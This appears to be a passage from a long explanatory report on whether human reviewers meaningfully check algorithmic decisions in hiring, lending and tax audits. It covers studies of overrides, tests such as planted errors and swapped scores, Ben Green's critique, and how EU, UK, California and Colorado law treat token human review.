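Rejecting advice more often helps only if the rejections are good ones. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied this at 15 firms that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire a yellow applicant when a green one was available.

*Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* (2016), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a comparison of managers who had similar applicants to choose from. Those who appeared to overrule the hiring test more often made worse hires on average, measured by how long the new workers stayed. According to the summary, relying on the test worked better than managers' discretion for identifying workers who would stay longer.

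This is stronger evidence about overrides than an online experiment, because the managers were hiring real people. But the study compares managers rather than individual decisions. One manager might rightly hire an applicant scored yellow who had done well in the same job elsewhere, then wrongly hire five more because they were pleasant in the interview. A ban on overrides would raise that manager's poor average but also lose the good hire.

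Length of stay is also only one part of being a good worker, since an excellent employee may leave after six months for a better job and a mediocre one may stay for years. It still matters a good deal to a firm that constantly has to replace and train people. The result is much weaker evidence about hiring lawyers or engineers, because their knowledge is more specialised and a manager from the same profession may be able to judge them better than a standard test can.

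### Lenders who can adjust the score

Some overrides did help in one lending study. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, worked with 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses and let them pay later, which is a form of lending. The companies used an agency called Credit2B, and Costello sits on its advisory board. Credit2B's model gave each customer a score from 0 to 100 and recommended how much credit to allow.

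At the end of November 2018, the agency gave a randomly chosen half of the companies an on-screen slider. Staff could use it to raise or lower the recommended credit if they had information about a customer that the model lacked. The other companies still saw a fixed number.

Departures from the recommendation increased by 18% more among the companies with the slider. These companies didn't lend more overall. They made many small cuts and a few large increases. Over the next three months, their customers' payment records and credit scores improved more than those of the other group's customers.

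All of that improvement came from customers that were private firms with no public accounts and no social media presence. For other customers, the companies without the slider did just as well. A supplier who talks to a small workshop every week may know that it has just won a large order, but is unlikely to know anything the model has missed about a listed company.

The results differed when several suppliers competed for the same customer. In those cases, companies with the slider took on worse credit risks, but their sales orders also grew more. A supplier might sensibly accept some late payments to win a valuable customer. Whether such an override counts as bad depends on whether the researcher measures late payments or sales.

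In *Technology is changing lending*, Andrew Sutherland questions whether private knowledge explains the extra departures. He points out that they were concentrated among newer customers, whom the supplier had had less time to get to know. The slider may have drawn people's attention to the credit limit. If so, the experiment is weaker evidence that lenders know better than the model, but it still shows that the design of a screen can change how often they depart from the model.

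*Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in car lending in which algorithmic decisions led to 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human ones. Human underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones. The gap was also larger around cut-offs where the underwriter's interests were likely to conflict with the lender's.

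This is awkward for banks that send their hardest cases to a loan officer. A complex loan is different from an unfamiliar borrower, which may explain the apparent conflict with the slider experiment. A complex file may contain dozens of figures that a model can combine better than a person. With an unfamiliar borrower, the useful facts may be missing from the file, and an officer can find them by phone.

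A bank that refers applications with scores near the cut-off to an officer should ask what information the officer can get that the model lacks. A score in that range shows only that the case is close according to the model. If the officer has the same payslips and credit report as the model and no time to contact the applicant, the bank has little reason to expect a better decision.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied loan records from a financial technology company that lends to small businesses. Loan officers there see an AI model's recommendation and then decide. The officers added more to profits when they used more soft information, which doesn't fit easily into a database, such as impressions from a conversation. They added less when their own interests differed from the company's.

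### Tax inspectors against an algorithm

Inspectors in Senegal did better than an algorithm at choosing whom to audit. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, studies an annual audit programme in which the tax authority let inspectors select half of the audits and used a simple risk-scoring algorithm to select the other half. Inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits the algorithm selected, and those audits detected 47% less evasion. Another version of the paper puts the shortfall at 89%, so its size is uncertain. That version also found that the algorithm did not reduce corruption.

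Local knowledge is the obvious explanation. The authority had only recently digitised its records, and an inspector may know, for example, that a shop declaring modest sales has three delivery vans outside. A model trained on richer data might have done better.

But the inspectors also audited the cases that the algorithm had chosen. They presumably recognised the cases they had picked themselves and may have worked harder on them. An inspector who suspects a firm of hiding income will keep looking for it, whereas one who doesn't know why a firm is on the list may stop after the routine checks. The amount of evasion detected therefore depends partly on the inspectors' effort, as well as on whether they or the algorithm chose better cases.

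Local staff also did better in the French audit figures, but the comparison in Senegal is fairer because both methods selected cases for the same annual programme.

In a study of property tax in Senegal, the algorithm outperformed officials. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, attribute the gap to officials' limited knowledge, not to collusion with taxpayers. The two Senegalese results are compatible, because an inspector may know a lot about the larger firms in a district, but no official can know the value of every house.

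Length of stay, profit and detected evasion all measure what the organisation gains. Length of stay leaves out good applicants whom both the manager and the test rejected, and detected evasion records an audit of an honest taxpayer as zero, however much trouble it caused. An override could be fairer to the person concerned and still count as a failure on each of these measures.

### Working conditions that favour agreement

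The companies in the slider experiment had more than 7,000 customers each on average. Spending ten minutes on every customer each month would take nearly 1,170 hours, the work of about seven full-time employees. Most customers will therefore get the recommended credit limit unless something draws attention to them.

Time limits probably have a similar effect, but the experiments don't show how large it is. Wilson and colleagues allowed four minutes for five CVs to imitate the pressure of real recruitment. Since everyone had the same four minutes, the results can't show whether people given twenty minutes would have followed the AI less.

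The evidence on paperwork is better. Before the slider was introduced, many of the suppliers' staff needed the agency's credit report to get a loan approved, and some could depart from its recommendation only with a senior manager's permission. Moving the slider changed the figure in the report, so staff could disagree with the model and still have the document they needed for approval. They then departed from the model more often, even though the slider added no information about their customers.

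Fear of blame can discourage even good overrides. The invented bank earns €300 on a repaid loan and loses €9,000 on a default. Suppose an officer approves 41 people below the cut-off whose real odds of repaying are 40 to 1. On average, 40 repay and one defaults, so the bank gains €3,000. The repaid loans look like any others, but the override form links the default to the officer. An officer who expects a reprimand for that one loan has good reason to refuse all 41 people.

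The bank could avoid this by judging officers on all their overrides together instead of investigating only the failures. It would need enough cases to do so fairly, because an officer who made ten such loans could easily have one default through bad luck.

Gaudeul and colleagues also interviewed 13 of the professionals from their experiment. The interviewees wanted clearer guidance on when to override a model and complained that they rarely learned whether a decision had turned out well. Without that feedback, a reviewer can't find out which outputs to distrust. The interviewees also saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own idea of fairness.

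Employers can change some of this. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically. The result carries more weight than a similar finding from online volunteers would, because the officers worked in a real lending operation. But the same encouragement would help little at a bank that caps overrides at eight and gives its officers two minutes per file.

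## How to test whether a review can change the outcome

A bank can't learn from experiments elsewhere whether its own loan officers' reviews make any difference. The agreement rate, the share of cases in which the officer signed what the software recommended, is the easiest figure to look up, but it is very weak evidence.

### What 95% agreement can mean

Suppose officers at three banks each review 1,000 recommendations and change 50 of them. All three banks have an agreement rate of 95%.

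| | Wrong recommendations | Errors the officers fix | Correct recommendations they reverse | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A: good model, careful officers | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Bank B: good model, officers who never look and change 50 at random | 50 | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 | About 95 |
| Bank C: poor model, officers who catch only the worst errors | 300 | 50 | 0 | 250 |

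The rate also doesn't show which way officers changed decisions. If they turned 50 approvals into refusals and no refusals into approvals, agreement would still be 95%, but the review would not have helped any refused applicant.

The consultation draft of *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), by the Dutch data protection regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, treats the override rate as a starting point for further investigation. The final version, from July 2025, still lists override rates among the figures to monitor, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The override rate is useful as a warning sign, for instance if it falls from 10% to 1% after the bank cuts staff. It would make a bad target, because officers could reach the required rate by behaving like those at Bank B.

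### The same file with a different score

A more direct test is to change the score and keep the rest of the file the same. The bank takes 100 closed applications and gives each one to two officers. One officer, chosen at random, sees a score of 640, and the other sees 560.

Suppose the officers approve 85% of the applications with the high score and 35% with the low one. The influence of the output is 85 − 35 = 50 percentage points. With 100 decisions on each side, the margin of error is about 12 points either way. If a higher score never turns an approval into a rejection, about 35 of every 100 applicants would be approved with either score, 15 would be rejected with either, and the outcome for the other 50 would depend on the score.

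A swing of 50 points isn't necessarily too much, since an accurate score should influence the officers. The bank will learn more if it separates close cases from those the documents settle. A swing that large may be sensible in close cases. But if the payslips and bank statements plainly show that the applicant can afford the loan, it suggests that officers aren't reading the documents or don't dare to rely on them.

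The bank could also compare approval rates for applicants who score 598 and 602, just either side of its cut-off of 600. On the invented scorecard, the risk of default is 3.4% at 598 and 3.0% at 602. If the approval rate jumps by 40 percentage points over such a small difference in risk, officers are following the software's recommendation to approve or refuse rather than the risk behind it.

The test has to use closed files, because a false score on an open one could lead an officer to wrongly refuse someone a loan. Officers may also notice that a score doesn't fit the file, especially if the software prints reasons for the score and the tester forgets to change them. The test covers only files that reach an officer, so it can't measure the score's effect on people whom the bank refuses automatically.

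### Files with planted errors

An organisation can test whether reviewers notice mistakes by deliberately planting some. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls this mystery shopping. A tax office might add 30 invented returns to the normal queue over a month, each flagged because of a known error. For example, a misplaced comma might make an ordinary deduction look enormous.

If the officials catch none of the 30 planted errors, the tax office can say with 95% confidence that they normally catch less than about 10% of such errors. Officials who catch a share *p* of errors would miss all 30 with probability (1 − *p*)³⁰, which is about 4% when *p* is 10%. With only five planted errors, the estimate would be much less precise, because officials who catch 45% of errors would still miss all five about one time in twenty. If the officials caught 15 of the 30, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere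 from 31% to 69%.

An official who rejects every flag would catch all 30 errors, so the tax office must also check how often officials reverse correct outputs. It should count an error as caught only if the official manages to change the result. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of a manager who sees at once that monitoring software has linked an alert to the wrong employee but was never shown how to correct the system.

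A test with planted errors shows only whether reviewers catch the kinds of error that the testers thought of. Officials who can spot a misplaced comma may still miss a child registered at the wrong address, because nothing in the file looks odd. They may also be more careful if they know that some files are tests. The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends planting errors partly to keep reviewers attentive, but only where this harms neither their work nor the people concerned.

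Monitoring can also discourage the corrections it is meant to encourage. The Dutch regulator describes how Polish employment offices introduced software that sorted unemployed people into profiles. The staff handbook said that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned staff that they would have to justify corrections to the ministry. Staff rarely corrected the profiles. An organisation that plants errors to test its reviewers would do better to publish the overall catch rate than to discipline reviewers who missed them.

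### Reading applications below the cut-off

Neither of these tests would have helped the applicant whose work history the logistics company's software misread, because the recruiter never opened her file. To check the cut-off itself, the company could have recruiters read 78 of its 780 rejected applications in full, chosen at random. The EDPS gives this 10% rate as an example for checking decision logs. At three minutes each, the 78 applications would take just under four hours to read, compared with 39 hours for all 780.

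The company should mix the applications from below the line with shortlisted ones and hide all the scores, because recruiters who know which applications fell below the line will expect them to be weak. If the recruiters would have interviewed six of the 78, the company can estimate that it rejected about 60 people worth interviewing. The range is wide, roughly 25 to 120, but even 25 would be a good reason to lower the cut-off or read more applications.

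A sample this size can easily miss a rare fault. It has only a 10% chance of including the applicant with the misread dates. If the software had made the same mistake with eight people, the chance of finding at least one would be 57%. The recruiters can also be wrong, and if they undervalue the same people as the model, the sample will make the cut-off look better than it is.

Random tax audits serve the same purpose. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests mixing randomly chosen people in with the selected ones, so officials can't assume every file is suspicious.

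Checking a sample doesn't make the other 702 rejections human decisions. The UK regulator's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026), rules out ad hoc spot-checks as meaningful involvement, because the decisions nobody checks still have none.

### Seventy-two seconds per file

The simplest test is to compare the time a reviewer has with the time a review takes, which requires only arithmetic. A reviewer who signs 400 files in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, even without a break. If reading a CV takes three minutes, the reviewer can read at most 160 of the 400 and must sign most of the files without having read the CV in full.

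The average time per file can show that a review is too fast, but not that a slower one is any good, since a reviewer with ten minutes per file may spend most of them on other work. The average can also hide a sensible division of time. In eight hours, a reviewer could spend half a minute on each of 380 files and 14 and a half minutes on each of another 20. Whether that works depends on how the reviewer picks the 20. If they are the files with the best scores, the model's output has determined which ones get careful attention.

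The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says the ideal amount of time for a review depends on the decision. It suggests going through the process several times with reviewers to see how long they need, using artificial data if necessary. The EDPS says reviewers should have no other tasks during a review and should get breaks after high-stakes or distressing decisions.

### Changing how people review

If the tests go badly, the organisation can change what reviewers see and when they see it.

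A bank can continuously measure how much a model's score influences loan officers by having them write down a decision before they see the score. This also avoids anchoring, the tendency to hold on to the first figure or label one sees. If an officer disagrees with the score on 20 files and then switches to match it on 15, the bank can look into what changed the officer's mind. But the officer has to read every file as if there were no model, which uses up most of the time the bank hoped to save. Officers may also cling to their own first answer when the score is right. Using this method on one file in ten would take less time and still show how officers judge without help. It wouldn't work for a recruiter whose list of candidates the software has already chosen.

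The Dutch regulator warns that a red risk score can suggest fraud where there is none. An official could instead see only the point to check, such as a deduction much larger than last year's. Hiding the score stops the official from treating it as a verdict, but it also removes useful information if the score is accurate. An official who receives only flagged returns still knows that each one has a flag, even if the screen doesn't show it.

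A recruiter can't check a score of 64 on its own, but if it comes with a reason such as "three-year gap in employment", they can check the dates in the CV. In experiments, though, explanations did not reliably make people more careful. Linking each reason to the relevant line of the original document might help more than a well-written paragraph. The EDPS also wants outputs to come with a confidence score, an estimate of how certain the model is. This could mislead the recruiter if the model has misread the CV, since a model can report high confidence in the wrong dates.

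**Random second readers.** For high-stakes decisions, the EDPS recommends having more than one person review each case independently and recording how often they disagree. If both readers see the same score, they may agree only because they both followed it, so the second should see neither the score nor the first reader's decision. Reading every file twice doubles the work, but a second reading of a random 40 of the 400 files takes four hours at six minutes each.

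If reviewers must explain agreement as well as overrides, agreeing is no longer the easier choice. But at half a minute per file, typing explanations for 400 files a day takes three hours and 20 minutes, and reviewers will soon paste in the same sentence each time. It would be harder to fake an answer to a narrower question, such as which document they checked and what it showed. Asking it on one file in ten would take only 20 minutes a day.

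Reviewers also need a way to report faults that affect more than one file. A recruiter who notices that the software has misread the dates on five CVs can correct those five, but the same fault may have caused 50 others to be rejected. The EDPS wants reviewers to have the authority to stop the whole system if they suspect such a problem, without fear of reprisal. Stopping it can be expensive if they turn out to be wrong, and few junior recruiters would dare to without a manager's support.

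### What the UK regulator expects

The ICO sets out five criteria for the person who reviews a decision. They should:

- assess it at a point when the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind it.

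The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision about a person, and the organisation should record the reviewer's part in each one. The ICO put this text out for consultation in March 2026. In November, its report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still listed the ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

The five criteria don't include a pass mark, so an employer could meet them all and still catch none of 30 planted errors. One of the ICO's examples shows how little a review might involve. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful human involvement.

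In an example from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, software flags a warehouse worker who clocked in later than colleagues, and the reviewer notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day. A manager who only rechecks the clocking-in times will confirm that the worker was late and never learn why. The authority therefore asks whether reviewers have, or can get, more information than the algorithm, which is a better question than whether they looked at the data.

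### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, challenges the assumption behind all of this, that a reviewer can do the job under the right conditions. He surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded from research on human judgement that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies expect. He also sees limits to how much better design can help, such as asking people to judge before they see the model's output.

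Green's second claim is that if the reviewer can't catch the errors, a rule requiring a reviewer doesn't protect anybody but makes the system look safe. An agency can then adopt a model it would otherwise have trouble defending, and point to the official who has the last word. When something goes wrong, that official gets the blame, although other people chose the model, the cut-off and the workload. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens repeats this warning, which Green and another researcher, Ben Wagner, raised at an event in 2024. It compares human intervention in such cases to a band-aid on an already broken process.

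Green wants an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and to produce evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then have to review and approve that case through a democratic process before the agency could use the system. Tests with planted errors and swapped scores could supply some of the evidence, because an agency can run them on old or invented files before the system affects anyone. The approach suits a tax authority better than a bank or an employer, because voters don't normally get to approve the software that banks and employers choose. Public approval could itself become a formality if the agency publishes a long document that nobody reads.

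The main reply to Green is that a reviewer can consider facts the model lacks, and removing the reviewer removes that chance. For example, the software may flag an empty address field as suspicious when it is empty because the person has a protected address. A careful approval process would catch some of these situations in advance, but not all. A system that is right about 99% of 100,000 taxpayers is still wrong about 1,000, and those taxpayers need to be able to reach a person.

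Green doesn't propose simply dropping human oversight, and he notes that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the mistaken risk scores they received. His argument is strongest against reviewers who see the same fields as the model, have 72 seconds and can't contact anyone, because they can't add new facts to the decision. An official who can phone the taxpayer and correct the record is worth keeping, even if they would be bad at spotting errors from the file alone.

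## When the law treats a signed decision as automated

Suppose the logistics company now has its recruiter open all 900 applications. The screen shows a match score of 64 for the applicant whose dates the software misread. The recruiter skims her CV for a minute without checking the dates and rejects her. At that pace, the 780 rejections take 13 hours, compared with 39 hours at three minutes each.

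This time, someone with the power to interview her has looked at her file and turned her down. Where she applied determines whether the law treats her rejection as automated and what the company then owes her.

### Token gestures under the GDPR

Article 22 doesn't define "solely". The main guidance is a joint document that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Under these guidelines, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If staff routinely apply the software's output without any real influence on the result, the decisions are still solely automated. Oversight has to be more than a token gesture. The person responsible for it needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

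The recruiter has the authority and is presumably competent to judge a planner's CV, but may not consider the relevant data. A minute is long enough to read the job titles, but not to compare the dates in the CV with those in the software's profile.

The guidelines sensibly set no minimum review time, since ten seconds is enough to reject an applicant who lacks a driving licence the job requires. The reason for a rejection is better evidence of human judgement than the time spent. A recruiter who can say that the applicant has never planned a delivery route has used the CV, unlike one who can say only that she scored 64. The pattern across all the files also matters. If a recruiter rejects everyone who scored below 70 after spending a minute on each, it is hard to believe that skimming the files affects the decisions.

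The applicant could also rely on the Court of Justice's "draws strongly" test. If recruiters almost always reject people with low scores, the score might count as the decision, and the minute a recruiter spent on the CV would be irrelevant. But the test comes from a case about a score that one company sold to another, and it is less clear how it applies to a score that an employer produces with its own recruiting software.

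If the rejection is solely automated, it is illegal unless an exception in Article 22 applies. Under the guidelines, automation may be necessary for entering into a contract when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications and can't practically sift them any other way. The logistics company received 900 applications, and a recruiter could read the rejected ones properly in a working week.

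### The Uber and Ola rulings

The best-known judgments on token review came on April 4, 2023, when the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed the accounts of several drivers in the United Kingdom and Portugal because it suspected them of fraud.

Uber argued that its software only raised the suspicion and that employees in a specialist risk team investigated and decided. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, partly because two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account permanently. The appeal court didn't think Uber had shown that the employees really influenced the outcome, and it called the human intervention "not much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not explained what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and the court also noted that nobody had spoken to the drivers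 personally beforehand.

The second signature therefore made no difference, since a second review adds very little if both employees look at the same alert and neither contacts the driver. The court also expected Uber to produce the evidence, which makes sense because a driver can't know what happened inside a risk team.

The logistics company would struggle to answer the same questions. It could show that its recruiter is qualified, but it has no record of what the recruiter considered during that minute. But an employer can't be expected to phone 780 applicants before rejecting them. Uber was accusing people of fraud and taking away work they already had, so a court could reasonably expect more of it than of a company filling one vacancy.

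In the Ola case, the court also treated two kinds of profile as automated decisions: a score for the probability that a driver was committing fraud, and an earnings profile that Ola used in allocating rides. Neither closed anyone's account, so the ruling supports the view that a ranking can count as a decision if it affects people's opportunities, even when someone else takes the final step.

### The fine for having no review

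The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's system temporarily blocked drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently blocked those whose ratings stayed low. Blocked drivers lost their income from Uber. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions.

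The fine is very large, but it is little help in judging token review, because the authority found that these decisions were fully automated. They resemble the decisions in the original version of the invented case, in which the recruiter rejected 780 people without opening their files. The 2023 judgment is a better guide to the one-minute skim. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed the fine, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

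Employers may soon get more specific answers. Each year, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, picks a topic for participating authorities to look into, and for 2027 it has chosen recruitment. If employers elsewhere resemble those the UK's regulator dealt with, many will say that Article 22 doesn't apply to them because a manager picks the candidates.

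### What would change under the Article 22 reform

The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 would replace the right "not to be subject to" a solely automated decision with a statement of when such decisions are allowed. They would still be allowed in the same three situations, when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. The main change is that an organisation could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

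At present, the fact that a recruiter could read the logistics company's 780 files in a week is a strong argument against automatic rejection. Under the Commission's text, that fact alone would not be enough to rule it out. The company would still have to give applicants the safeguards in Article 22(3), including the chance to have a person intervene.

There is a reasonable argument for letting companies automate decisions openly and giving rejected applicants a human review if they ask for one. Under the current rules, a company can gain by having someone skim each CV for a minute, because if a court accepts the skimming as human involvement, applicants lose the safeguards that apply to automated decisions. A company that could automate openly would have less reason to stage a review. But the change would also make it much easier to automate decisions that people now make properly, and rejected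 applicants would have to ask for attention that they arguably should have had from the start.

The proposal keeps the word "solely", so it would not settle what to make of a one-minute skim.

An early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the Commission's change. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed on its negotiating position on October 21, 2026. Its *Digital rulebook* (2026) describes that position as simplifying the rules on data protection, privacy and cyber reporting. The existing Article 22 applies until the Council and the European Parliament agree on a final text.

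### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their purpose. Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to those it classifies as high-risk. The high-risk systems listed in Annex III include AI for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, and AI for assessing people's creditworthiness, unless it is used to detect financial fraud.

A system on the list can be exempt from the high-risk classification if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task. But this exception never applies to a system that profiles people. The logistics company's software does this when it uses candidates' personal data to give them a match score, so it would be high-risk however long the recruiter spent on each CV.

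The Act splits the duty of human oversight between the system's vendor and the employer that deploys it. Under Article 14, the vendor must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

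The vendor could therefore meet its part of the duty with a clear screen, good instructions and a working override button. The employer would then be responsible for giving a recruiter only 13 hours to review 780 files. The Act doesn't set a minimum review time, but a recruiter with one minute per CV hardly has the necessary support. Even if the employer breaches this duty, the Act doesn't automatically cancel the rejection, so the applicant would still need the GDPR or discrimination law to challenge it.

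The Act also does not cover software that only follows rules written by people. An employer's own knock-out question would normally fall outside it. But a rejection based on that question alone could still be a solely automated decision under the GDPR. Lenders may argue about whether a simple scorecard counts as AI.

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include selecting tax returns. It does include some uses of AI in law enforcement, but under recital 59, systems intended for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as law enforcement systems. A model that picks returns for an ordinary audit will therefore usually fall outside the high-risk rules, even though its output may determine who faces months of questions.

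The high-risk list does cover AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential public assistance, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim it. The Dutch childcare benefits model would probably be covered, although tax authorities ran it. Classification depends on a system's purpose, so the same office could have to follow the high-risk rules for its benefits model but not for its audit model.

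An amendment in June 2026 postponed the rules for the systems in Annex III from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2, 2028. Systems already on the market before the rules apply are generally covered only after a significant change in their design, with a separate deadline in 2030 for those intended for public authorities. An unchanged hiring tool could therefore be exempt, but a product that changes its language model every few months may not stay exempt for long.

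### The UK's test

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with a test of whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. A match score is profiling, so the more the recruiter relies on it, the harder it is for the company to call the involvement meaningful.

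The ICO classes rejections as solely automated when a manager only glances at the candidates marked red, and the one-minute skim is very similar. An employer could argue that a minute is longer than a glance. That argument might succeed for a one-page CV that plainly lacks a required qualification, but not for one whose only obvious fault is a score of 64.

The EU and the UK would therefore probably classify this rejection the same way, but with different consequences. In the EU, the company needs one of the three exceptions. In the UK, the 2025 act generally allows solely automated decisions, with tighter limits on those that use especially sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The company must still tell the applicant about the decision and let her respond, contest it and ask for human intervention. So a British employer risks less than an EU one by admitting that it automates its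 rejections.

The act also lets ministers issue regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. They could use this power to accept or rule out a review like the recruiter's without a new act of Parliament.

### California: software that replaces the decision-maker

Colorado and California both begin applying new rules to automated decisions on January 1, 2027, and they draw the line in very different places. California's rules, which belong to its consumer privacy law, cover only software that replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains, software substantially replaces a person if the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. For a review to count as human involvement, the reviewer must:

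- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The recruiter clearly passes the last part and could pass the first after a short training course on what a score of 64 means. The second part is harder because "analyse" suggests more than glancing over a page, so a court or regulator could well decide that a one-minute skim falls short. But the company makes the first assessment itself, and it may conclude that the recruiter analysed the score and the CV because they saw both.

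California's test for a reviewer is close to the European guidance, but its rules exempt more businesses. They cover a business only if it has annual revenue of roughly $28 million or more, handles the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns over half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. A transport firm with $10 million in revenue and a few thousand customers could use software to reject every applicant without being covered.

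The rules also apply only to the "provision or denial" of a service or opportunity, so they may not apply when a lender's model leads it to offer someone a loan at a much higher rate. California's privacy law excludes much of the data that banks hold about borrowers, because federal financial privacy law covers it.

California's SB 947 deals with automated systems used to discipline or dismiss workers, so it wouldn't help the rejected applicant.

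### Colorado: a score that someone has seen

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to software that "materially influences" important decisions about people, including decisions about jobs and loans. The software's output meets that test if it is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, such as by ranking or scoring people or constraining the choice in some other way. The law excludes incidental, trivial or clerical uses.

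An employer that avoids California's rules by involving a person may still be covered in Colorado. Colorado's law has no size threshold and also applies to non-profit organisations.

To apply this definition, someone has to find out how much a score influenced a recruiter, and the recruiter may not know. Colorado's attorney general addressed this with a presumption in the rules adopted on November 19, 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. If software produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews it before or during decision-making, the output is "presumed to Materially Influence" the decision.

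For the logistics company, the presumption applies as soon as the recruiter sees the 64. The company can rebut it with evidence about how the recruiter decided. The rules list several kinds:

- the person independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output;
- they had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- they had the authority to conduct their own review;
- they had expertise in the subject;
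- the employer made a decision that was not consistent with the output.

In the rules' hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. An employer can't rebut it if its manager hires the first person on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

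The recruiter who skims a CV for one minute falls between these two managers, but much closer to the second. The recruiter looked at something other than the score and had both authority and expertise. But the company would struggle to show that one minute was "reasonably necessary" time when it estimates that reading a CV takes three. It would also need a record of what the recruiter learned from the CV. Staney quotes the law firm Fisher Phillips as warning, "Saying 'a human made the final call' is not, by itself, a rebuttal."

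Overrides, the last kind of evidence on the list, are the easiest to misuse, because reviewers who changed recommendations at random would also produce many of them. They would be much better evidence if the employer also recorded the reasons for them and checked whether they corrected mistakes.

An employer could avoid the presumption by hiding the score until the recruiter has recorded a decision. The recruiter would have to keep to that decision after seeing the score, or the score would again be part of the decision process. The employer would also have to give the recruiter all the files. If the software has already chosen the 120 that the recruiter reads, it has constrained the decision for the other 780, and the statute's definition covers those decisions without the presumption.

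The law makes an exception for tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review, but not if the tool produces an inference that materially influences the outcome. A summary that describes someone's experience as lacking depth contains such an inference, so a vendor couldn't qualify for the exception just by removing the score from its product and keeping that written assessment.

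The table gives the likely result for four versions of the recruiter's review, assuming that the company is large enough for California's rules.

| What the recruiter does | EU and UK | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects without opening the file | Solely automated | Covered | Covered |
| Sees the score and skims the CV for a minute | Probably solely automated | Probably covered | Presumed covered, and hard to rebut |
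| Sees the score, reads the whole application and records a reason from it | Human decision | Not covered | Presumed covered, but the employer can probably rebut it |
| Reads every application and decides before seeing any score | Human decision | Not covered | Not presumed covered |

The main difference is in the third row. California's rules don't cover a decision made by a careful recruiter, whereas in Colorado the recruiter's care only gives the employer a good defence, which it loses if it has kept no records. Germany's highest civil court took a similar approach to credit scores when it required SCHUFA to cast doubt on the link between a score and a refusal. In both Colorado and Germany, the burden of proof falls on a company that has the evidence or can arrange to get it. New York City's Local Law 144 is easier on employers because each one decides for itself whether it relies on its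 software enough for the law to apply.

The presumption determines only whether Colorado's duties apply, such as telling rejected applicants what role the software played and, where commercially reasonable, offering a human review. It doesn't establish that the employer discriminated or chose the wrong person.

Colorado also goes further than California on lending. Its law can cover a loan on much worse terms than similar borrowers get, if those terms are likely to materially limit, delay or effectively deny access to credit. The adopted rules expressly include loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). A bank therefore has to consider software it uses on existing customers, such as a model that helps decide which borrowers may postpone a payment.

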